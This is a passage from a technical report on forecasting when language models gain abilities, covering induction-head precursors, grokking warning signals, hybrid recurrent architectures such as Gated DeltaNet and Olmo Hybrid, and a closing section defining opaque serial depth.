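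| BLiMP | 2019 (GPT-2) | Most categories, in a review of results up to July 2025 | Models remained weaker where grammar depends on meaning |
| Contrast sets | 2020 | No single date | A pass cannot confirm the ability |
| Winoground | 2022 | 2025 by matching, but not by the original score | No clear link to a later ability |
| Reversal curse | 2023 | No clear date | Models could already reverse facts given in the prompt |
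| Horse riding an astronaut | 2022 | Late 2025 with a detailed prompt, April 2026 with a plain one | Pictures with longer chains of relations |
| Alexander's five prompts | 2022 | June 2025 | The same model still failed on prompts with more parts |

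## Do internal precursors give warning during training?

Researchers can gather evidence much faster within training runs than across generations of models. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and researchers can examine these to see whether part of a mechanism, called a precursor, forms before the ability that depends on it. Researchers have tested the early-warning claim most directly in training runs of small models, because these take little enough compute to repeat dozens of times.

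### Induction heads

The best-studied precursor belongs to a mechanism for repeating text. Each block of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head moves information between tokens in its own pattern. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and has to predict the next word. The mechanism has three steps:

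1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mrs" finds the token that carries this information, which is "Dursley".
3. The induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, even random ones, but they can also cause mistakes. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

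Standard transformers need at least two layers to form induction heads, because the mechanism has two steps and the second uses the result of the first. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed neither change. The researchers then altered the architecture so that a head could see each token together with the one before it. With this change, one-layer models also gained the ability, and deeper models gained it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability, but for large models the evidence is only correlational.

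An induction head can't serve as an early warning, because it forms at the same time as the ability. The previous-token head is a better candidate, since the induction head can't work without it. But the previous-token head could form only moments before the induction head.

### Grokking

Researchers have also looked for precursors of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 100 + 50 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums.

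They then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns the numbers a and b into angles, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c using waves of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

where k is a whole number. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the bracket equals 113, so the wave is at its maximum of 1. The network mostly used five values of k.

This gave the researchers two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. One is the network's loss when they kept only the five waves in its output, and the other is its loss when they removed only those waves. Applied to the earlier checkpoints, the measures divided training into three phases:

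| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The wave mechanism forms | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises suddenly to nearly 100% |

The measures began to change about 8,000 passes before accuracy jumped. But nobody could have used them as a warning during that run, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find out which waves to measure. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

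Later work has tried signals that don't require a finished mechanism. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a small transformer gave to the right answers on 100 examples. They fitted a simple linear rule to how these probabilities changed over a short stretch of training, and raised an alarm when the rule's error rose far above its usual level. They tested this on 17 new runs, of which 5 grokked:

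| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error reaches 5 times its usual level once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error stays above 10 times its usual level for two periods | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error reaches 20 times its usual level once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

Under the middle rule, 4 of the 10 alarms (40%) were correct, while 29% of all runs grokked. On another set of random seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and missed every run that grokked. A long lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that nearly always goes off will easily produce one.

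*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports a more consistent signal. Xu applied the same two training updates in both orders and measured how far apart the resulting networks were. This difference rose sharply before grokking in 11 of 12 runs on SCAN, a task where the model turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions. It also rose sharply before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a simple state-tracking task, where the model tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Changes that amplified the difference also sped up grokking on both tasks.

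The lead time on SCAN was roughly

lead = 0.149 × (step at which the model groks)^1.18

A model that grokked at step 1,700 would have given about 970 steps of warning, or 57% of the run up to that point, while one that grokked at step 10,000 would have given about 7,800, or 78%. It is hard to use the alarm to predict when grokking will happen, because the formula for the warning time depends on the grokking step itself. Another candidate signal, which measures how strongly the network's changes line up in a single direction, came before grokking on the bracket task and modular arithmetic but after it on SCAN.

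### Grammar and facts

Precursors also appear when models learn from ordinary text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT and measured how well its attention heads linked grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. This structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in loss, at roughly 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, rose sharply soon afterwards. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics, so a scoring threshold didn't produce them.

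To test whether grammatical ability depended on the structure, the researchers rewarded or penalised it during training. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Treatment of the attention structure | BLiMP accuracy | Loss on text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1.77 |
| Rewarded throughout | 74% | 2.39 |
| Penalised throughout | 67% | 2.02 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 75% | 1.75 |

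Penalising the structure throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the rise depended on it. But the model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had partly found another way to judge sentences. Strengthening the structure didn't improve grammar, and across random seeds, models with more of it were no better at grammar. A forecaster could use the structure's appearance as a sign that grammatical ability was about to improve, but couldn't predict the size of the improvement from the structure's strength.

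In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found a longer delay. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall, then made no visible progress for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

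During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when it had to supply a fact. The researchers tested how much this mattered by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a checkpoint of an earlier run. Patterns from late in the plateau sped up learning, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because the model had at first learned to attend to the type of fact instead of the name. A forecaster tracking this mechanism would have seen it move in the wrong direction first. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, so its length in one dataset may not carry over to another.

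Copying attention patterns works in ordinary language models too. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last Pythia checkpoint that couldn't do a task with the first that could. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into up to 16 heads of the earlier one produced most of the ability, which shows that attention was the bottleneck. The experiment doesn't show any lead time, because the patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

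### Forecasting from the training settings alone

For induction heads, a precursor has to compete with a forecast that developers can make before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads form is about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the batch size (the number of texts the model processes per update) and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. With 512 texts, it gives about 780, although the model reads far more text in those 780 updates. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

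The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so a precursor is worth tracking only if it can predict which of those runs will be early and which will be late.

### Thirty models that differ only in their random seed

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe tested this by training 30 two-layer transformers, with identical settings but different random seeds, on an invented language in which each token depended on the one before it and some passages repeated. Howe counted the ability as present when repetition lowered a model's loss by at least 2 units in two consecutive tests. A drop of 2 units means the model gave the right token roughly seven times the probability it would have had without the repetition.

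The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, where the score measures how much attention the head pays to the preceding token. Howe compared the alarm with two signals that don't require looking inside the model:

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time the ability appeared | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
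| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early, partial copying | −0.03 | Not given |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the signal put the 30 runs in exactly the right order. The loss threshold ordered them as well as the precursor did, though Howe gave it an advantage by choosing the best threshold with hindsight. But the loss threshold usually detected the jump only as it began, and in the worst case it was 25 steps late. Howe originally planned to compare the signals by correlation alone, which would have hidden this difference in timing, the one that matters to a forecaster.

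The internal precursor predicts when the ability will appear modestly better than the training settings do. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing step 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps, or about 13%. Howe calibrated a 300-step forecast window on half of the runs, and the ability appeared within the window in all 15 of the others.

Howe then fixed the rule before training any more models, predicting that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In the first blind test, which used a wider model and less repetition, the prediction was correct in 10 of 10 runs. In the second, which used a different invented language, it was correct in 9 of 10. If the true success rate were only 70%, the chance of 19 or more successes in 20 runs would be less than 1%. Howe recorded the rules and predictions in a public code repository, not with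 an independent registry.

### Manufactured negatives

All 30 models gained the ability, so these runs alone can't show how often the alarm is wrong. An alarm that went off at step 5,000 in every run, whatever the model was doing, would have caught all 30 events with no false alarms. A run in which the model doesn't gain the ability is also an imperfect test, because the model might have gained it with more training.

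Howe therefore ran manufactured negatives, training runs in which the ability cannot form. Ten models trained on the same language without any repeated passages, so they had nothing to learn copying from. Another five had only one layer. The alarm didn't go off in any of the 15. Howe had expected false alarms in the runs without repetition, but the previous-token heads didn't form there. Each next token depended only on the current one, so information about the previous token didn't help predict the next one.

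In real text, information about the previous token has many other uses. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any reward for predictions they could have made by copying alone. The attention pattern typical of induction heads weakened but didn't disappear, possibly because previous-token information was still useful for something else.

Howe tested this with a "trap" language, in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without repetition. The original alarm went off in all 10 runs where the ability couldn't form, as early as step 650. Early copying behaviour, used alone, also gave some false alarms. Howe then applied a rule, fixed in advance, that required both signals in the same test. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs, and in 10 ordinary runs it predicted the order of events perfectly, with a median lead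 of 1,900 steps.

Across all the experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 manufactured negatives, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. A more general problem is that manufactured negatives only test for failures the forecaster has already thought of. If Howe had stopped after the first language, the simple alarm would have looked perfectly reliable.

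### The 1.19 rule

The fixed delay of about 975 steps failed when training became slower. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe looked for something that stayed constant and found that, across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the event. Dividing 1 by 0.843 gives the rule

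step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

with a forecast range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step.

If the alarm goes off at step 12,000 in a slow run, the rule predicts that the ability will appear at step 14,280, with a range from 13,320 to 16,320. The old rule would have predicted it between steps 12,825 and 13,125, which is too early.

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. All five events fell within the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. But five runs is a small sample, and the range is wide. For an alarm at step 5,500, it spans 1,375 steps, while the earliest and latest events in the original 30 runs were only 1,750 steps apart. The rule is therefore more useful when a developer has changed the speed of training than for telling similar runs apart.

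The rule's lead time is also a fixed share of the training so far, so it gives little warning of abilities that appear early. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form 1% to 2% of the way through training in large models. If training took 100 days and the ability appeared at the end of day 2, the alarm would come less than eight hours earlier.

### From small models to frontier models

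The order of events does hold in larger models. Howe examined checkpoints from five sets of Pythia models and two generations of OLMo, and in all seven the previous-token head formed before the model could copy. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and the copying ability was still absent, but the ability had appeared by the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion. Those checkpoints are too far apart to give a precise lead time. All five Pythia sets also used the same batch and text sizes and gained the ability at about the same point, so they can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

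A developer of a frontier model would face three further problems.

Most dangerous capabilities have no known precursor. Researchers could identify the previous-token head as a precursor because they had already worked out, step by step, how a simple ability works. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model finds an unknown security flaw. Binding and state tracking are better candidates because researchers have described parts of both mechanisms. But they have done so mostly in fully trained models, so they would still have to find out which part forms first, how long before the rest it forms, and whether it also forms for unrelated reasons.

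Developers also train their largest model only once, but Howe needed 15 runs to calibrate the first forecast and 33 blocked runs to measure false alarms. A developer could do this with small models, but would have to assume that the timing carries over to a large one. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Aoyama and colleagues found that size didn't affect when induction heads formed, whereas Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models learned a repetition task earlier on average, and that some smaller ones never learned it. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across random seeds, though some runs differed substantially.

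Finally, training recipes change between generations, and sometimes during a run. Howe's earlier experiments on 466 grokking runs show that such a change can make an alarm fail. The version with the fewest false alarms gave a median lead of 10,400 steps under normal conditions but none after a change in the training method, because it relied on background signals that the change had disrupted. A simpler signal still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms. Another signal first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly been detecting which runs Howe had modified, and it failed a pre-registered test.

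## What happens when an architecture removes a limit

If a narrow limit holds back broad ability, a model built without the limit should do better than an otherwise similar model that has it. Comparing two such models is a cleaner test than comparing generations of models, which differ in many ways at once. State tracking suits this test because, in theory, it is difficult for standard transformers but not for some recurrent layers. Several developers now release hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with attention layers.

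### Gated DeltaNet

A recurrent layer keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process text one token at a time. In newer ones the update is linear, so a chip can process many tokens at once during training. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) introduced one such layer, Gated DeltaNet.

Its memory is a grid of numbers, S. For each token the layer computes a key k (a vector of length 1 that marks where to store something), a value v (what to store) and a query q (what to look up). It then calculates

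S_t = α_t · S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that also depend on the token.

The gate, α, fades the whole memory, which is useful when a text changes subject. The other part, the delta rule, edits one entry by removing a share β of the value stored under the key k and adding the same share of the new value. When α and β are both close to 1, the new value replaces the old one, and values under unrelated keys stay as they were. Mamba2, another widely used recurrent layer, has a gate but no delta rule, so it can erase one item only by fading all of them.

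### Why swaps need negative eigenvalues

The factor I − βkkᵀ changes the memory only in the direction of k, where it multiplies the contents by 1 − β. That multiplier is one of the matrix's eigenvalues, and the others are all 1. Since β is between 0 and 1, the multiplier can shrink the contents but never reverse their sign. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proposed doubling β, so that the multiplier can fall as low as −1.

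Suppose the memory holds x = 4 and y = 7 in two slots, and the program swaps them. The layer can choose k = (1, −1)/√2, the direction that measures the difference between the slots, and write no new value. With α = 1 and β at its maximum, the results are:

| Version | Multiplier along k | Matrix | New contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | ½ ½ / ½ ½ | 5.5 and 5.5 |
| β doubled | −1 | 0 1 / 1 0 | 7 and 4 |

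The original version erases the difference between the two numbers, so the memory no longer shows which variable held which. The doubled version keeps the sum and flips the sign of the difference, which swaps the numbers exactly. In a real network α and β only approach their maximum values, so the layer must set them very precisely to perform a long series of swaps.

The light switch from the earlier discussion of state tracking needs a negative multiplier too. A layer can track it with one number h that starts at 0 and becomes 1 − h at every flip. Without the minus sign, h settles down or keeps growing over a long run of flips, until rounding makes one state indistinguishable from the next. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can't solve this problem at every length if all its multipliers are real and non-negative. They also trained simple recurrent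 networks on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested them on sequences of up to 256. The original version did no better than guessing, while the version that allowed negative values was perfect.

### Tracking and recall together

Recurrent layers have their own weakness, because a memory of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, whereas attention can look back at any earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that needs both recurrence and attention. A program stores a long list of bits and five variables that point to positions in the list. It swaps the variables many times and then looks up the bit that one of them points to. The paper proves that a hybrid model can solve this task at any length, while a fixed-depth transformer can't follow the swaps (under the usual conjecture) and a recurrent model can't store the list.

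They then trained small models on swaps, recall and the combined task, showing the models some of the intermediate states. Random guessing gives 20% on swaps and 50% on the other two.

| Model | Swaps | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Accuracy falls quickly with length | Near-perfect | Falls with length |
| Gated DeltaNet only | Near-perfect | 68% with 128 bits | Falls with length |
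| Hybrid | Near-perfect | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| Hybrid without negative eigenvalues | 36% after 128 swaps | Perfect | 57% after 128 swaps |

In small models trained on the task, then, the change of architecture removes the limit, and the negative eigenvalues are what make the difference.

### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

To test whether this helps with ordinary text, the same researchers built Olmo Hybrid, a version of Olmo 3 that also has 7 billion parameters. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention that covers only the most recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

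The comparison is close but not exact. Olmo Hybrid used a slightly better mix of data, a different learning-rate schedule and two fewer heads per layer. Its mid-training, a shorter second stage on selected data, used a batch twice as large and merged the results of two runs.

Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The rest of the results are more mixed:

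| Test | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP (programming problems that neither model's developers used during development) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

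Better state tracking should help most with code, yet Olmo Hybrid was behind on both programming tests after pretraining. After mid-training it was slightly ahead on the main code tests and level on LBPP, but after training on long texts it fell 0.9 points behind on LBPP. However, these tests measure how well a model writes programs. A fair test of the theory would measure how well it predicts what a program will do, which depends more directly on state tracking.

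On RULER, the test of long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Part of this gain came from a new way of adapting the model to long texts, which drops its position encoding. With the method Olmo 3 had used, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture alone accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. The new method may work well partly because recurrent layers already carry information about order, in which case the architecture also contributed to the other 8. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid with either method scored slightly lower than Olmo 3.

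The advantage mostly disappeared on problems that take long written reasoning. After both models trained on examples of such reasoning, Olmo Hybrid was 5.6 points ahead on MMLU but 2.4 and 3.4 points behind on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. We would expect this if a chain of thought already gets around the limit. But Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data, designed for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well. They also had trouble running the model, because rounding errors can build up as a recurrent layer updates its memory, and scores dropped steeply with the wrong software settings.

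The version of Olmo 3 with recurrent layers did no better than chance on StateBench's swap problems, which makes it harder to credit state tracking for the gains. Since the model didn't learn to track swaps, that ability can't explain its higher MMLU score, but it may have learned simpler kinds of state tracking that these problems don't measure.

### The gain in the scaling law

One pair of models can't show whether the benefit grows with scale. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, recording the loss at five amounts of data for each. They fitted the results to

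L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (This α and β have nothing to do with the ones in Gated DeltaNet.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. A and B set how much size and data a model needs, while the exponents set how fast the loss falls as each grows.

The exponents were statistically indistinguishable across architectures. When the researchers fixed both at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0), and the intervals didn't overlap. A and E didn't clearly differ between the architectures.

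A 12% reduction in B saves more data than it may seem to. If everything else is equal, the hybrid needs

(83.7 / 94.9)^(1/0.22) ≈ 0.56

times as many tokens to reach the same loss. That is a saving of about 44%, close to what the 7-billion-parameter models showed. The researchers' own projection, which lets the exponents vary, is that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.7 times at 7 billion and 1.9 times at 70 billion. The last figure is a long extrapolation. Even for a training budget of 10^22 operations, the interval for the difference in loss includes zero.

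The hybrid therefore improves along nearly the same curve as the transformer, with a head start. If a developer quadruples its training data with each generation, needing 1.7 times less data is worth a little over a third of a generation. That is valuable, but it isn't a capability jump. Anyone who took the removal of this limit as a warning of a jump would have been wrong, at least at this size.

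### Why removing a limit might change only a constant

Merrill and colleagues explain the result with the quantization model of scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. In this model, predicting text consists of a huge number of separate tasks, and a network has either learned a given task or hasn't. Some tasks come up constantly and others very rarely, with frequencies that follow a power law:

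p_k ∝ k^−(a+1)

where k is the task's rank and a is a positive constant. A network learns a task once it has seen enough examples, so it learns the common ones first. Every task is a small jump, but there are so many that the total loss falls smoothly.

To this Merrill and colleagues add a fraction ε of tasks that an architecture can't express. A network can still approximate such a task by memorising many individual cases, but it needs more examples, T′ instead of T. If it eventually does as well on these tasks as on the others, the data coefficient is proportional to

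(1 − ε) · T^(a/(a+1)) + ε · T′^(a/(a+1))

The exponent in the scaling law depends only on a, which describes the text and not the network. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B, but the same exponent. This matches the measurements.

A gain of this size requires a surprisingly large ε. Suppose the hybrid can express every task, and the transformer needs 100 times as many examples for each task it can't express. With an exponent of 0.22, the measured difference in B implies that the transformer can't express about 8% of all tasks. If it needs 1,000 times as many examples, the figure is about 4%. Text does contain some swaps and other hard tracking problems, but even 4% seems like a lot. Merrill and colleagues warn against taking the model's exact numbers too seriously.

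Their own experiments also contain evidence against the explanation. They compared hybrids with and without negative eigenvalues, using bits per byte, a form of loss for which lower is better:

| Architecture | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba2 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 0.714 | 0.667 |
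| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues | 0.717 | 0.669 |

Removing the negative eigenvalues ruined state tracking on the synthetic tests, but here it made no clear difference, and which version did better varied among the smaller models. The poor result for Mamba2 fits the theory, since Mamba2 can't track hard state changes either. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the eigenvalue result conflicts with the theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, or that even without negative eigenvalues it may be able to solve some problems that transformers can't. They also found that Olmo Hybrid's training was more stable than Olmo 3's, which could have helped by itself.

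### Mixing neighbouring tokens

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, offers a much simpler candidate for that other advantage. The study trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens each. Half of them had Canon layers, which add to each token's representation h a weighted sum of itself and the three tokens before it:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_{t−1} + w₂h_{t−2} + w₃h_{t−3}

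where each weight w applies separately to every number in the representation. This increases a transformer's parameter count by 0.15% at most. With Canon layers and a small change to the position encoding, an 8-billion-parameter transformer reached the ordinary version's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The savings at other sizes ranged from 25% to 37%.

Allen-Zhu also compared Gated DeltaNet with gated linear attention, which fades its memory and adds new values without correcting old ones. The study used improved versions of both and gave them the same memory size, the same division of parameters and the same training data in the same order. Both already did some mixing of neighbouring tokens, and the Canon versions added more. The table shows average scores on 13 standard benchmarks:

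| Parameters | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Gated linear attention with Canon | Gated DeltaNet with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

Gated DeltaNet's lead almost vanished. The two models' training losses became nearly identical, though Gated DeltaNet still led by one point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may mostly be a complicated way of passing information between neighbouring tokens, and that whether training can find a computation matters far more than whether the architecture can express it. Olmo 3's recurrent version appears to have failed on StateBench because training never found a computation that its architecture could express.

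Some of Olmo Hybrid's 49% saving may come from the short convolutions in its Gated DeltaNet layers. These convolutions mix each token with the three before it, and standard attention layers like Olmo 3's have nothing equivalent. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the data differ and MMLU scores fluctuate by two or three points from one checkpoint to the next.

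But Allen-Zhu's study doesn't test the state-tracking explanation, because it kept β between 0 and 1, so neither recurrent layer could perform a swap. Neighbour mixing can't be the full explanation either, because Mamba2 layers normally include a short convolution too, and the Mamba2 hybrid performed worse than the transformer at 1 billion parameters.

*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces another recurrent layer that improves on Gated DeltaNet. Its non-linear update makes it better at tracking state but slower to train. In a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, the layer lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with Gated DeltaNet, using a recurrent memory a third of the size. It scored perfectly on state tracking with three objects, which a transformer can also track in theory. The two layers differ in several other ways, so the better language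 modelling may have little to do with tracking.

### Small tests that predicted large differences

Allen-Zhu's results are more encouraging for narrow tests as a method. Allen-Zhu had earlier trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks, each designed to isolate one skill. Those experiments indicated that Canon layers would help transformers, that gated linear attention with Canon would match Gated DeltaNet and beat Mamba2, and that purely recurrent models would be poor at retrieving information from their input. Standard benchmarks showed almost none of this at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic research, but the larger runs confirmed all three predictions.

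Even at 8 billion parameters, the retrieval problem still did not show up in standard benchmarks. One Gated DeltaNet model averaged 67.9, slightly above a transformer's 67.1. Allen-Zhu gave models five sentences stating people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and asked for the first person's year. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the Gated DeltaNet model answered correctly 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%. A popular retrieval test showed little of this gap because the model only has to find an artificial sentence about a "magic number", which stands out from the surrounding text.

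A synthetic run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs, so this is a cheap way to learn which architecture will be better at what. But the small tests predicted only how architectures would rank, while this report is concerned with when a model will gain an ability and whether a broader capability will follow. The same author designed both the small tests and the large ones, and a prediction about two-step reasoning remains unconfirmed because even the largest models could barely do it.

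The study is also a reason to be careful with the ablation of negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues' largest models in that experiment had 1 billion parameters and were trained on about 160 billion tokens, close to the scale at which Allen-Zhu found that architectural differences disappear. They could have missed a small benefit from negative eigenvalues, but it is unlikely to be as large as the benefit of switching to a hybrid, which was easy to detect in the same experiment.

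### Hybrid models already in use

Several developers had released large hybrid models by early 2026, mostly without the feature that matters for swaps:

| Models | Recurrent layer | Negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | No |
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | A variant of Gated DeltaNet | No |
| Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia), Falcon H1 | Mamba2 | No |
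| Olmo Hybrid (Allen Institute for AI) | Gated DeltaNet | Yes |

Hybrids are attractive mainly because they need less memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in a model shaped like Olmo 3 stores 512 mebibytes, and a common memory-saving version stores 128 mebibytes. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 mebibyte, however long the text is. Hybrids would probably have spread for this reason even if nobody had cared about state tracking.

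A forecaster therefore can't infer from the word "hybrid" that a model has overcome the limit. That depends on the range of one number in the update equation, which developers may not mention in an announcement. The range is also easy to change. Grazzi and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the wider range and found that training remained stable and overall language modelling was about as good. Their modified DeltaNet (the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, without the gate) also predicted code and mathematical text better than the original. This is some of the best evidence that negative eigenvalues help outside synthetic tests.

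### An experiment that could settle the cause

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to add one feature at a time to models of about 8 billion parameters and keep everything else the same:

| Model | What it adds to the one above | What a gain would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing (the baseline) | – |
| Transformer with Canon layers | Neighbour mixing | Local mixing helps |
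| Hybrid with gated linear attention and Canon | A simple recurrent memory | Recurrence helps without the delta rule |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and Canon | The delta rule | Correcting stored values helps |
| The same hybrid with negative eigenvalues | The ability to swap | Harder state tracking helps |

Allen-Zhu estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. One run of each would therefore cost about $500,000, and three random seeds for each about $1.5 million, which a large laboratory or a government institute could afford.

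Ordinary text may not teach the last model to use its extra ability, so the researchers should retrain the last two models with some program traces that show how variables change, and confirm on StateBench that only the last one learns to track long series of swaps. They could then compare the two on predicting what real programs do and on finding flaws in them, with and without written reasoning. If the last model did much better on those tasks but about the same on MMLU, that would be direct evidence that the limit had held back a particular capability.

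## Sequential reasoning without written steps

Besides replacing some of a model's layers, developers can change how many steps a single pass takes, or let the model carry unwritten results from one pass to the next. These changes matter for safety because people can read a model's written reasoning, but can't yet reliably read the computation inside the network.

### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable step. To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit whose gates work on numbers. Each gate either applies a function to one number or combines two, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. Because a gate takes at most two numbers, adding n numbers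 requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. After each hidden layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Layer | Multiply by weights | Add up the inputs | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (1 input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (4 inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
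| Output (4 inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

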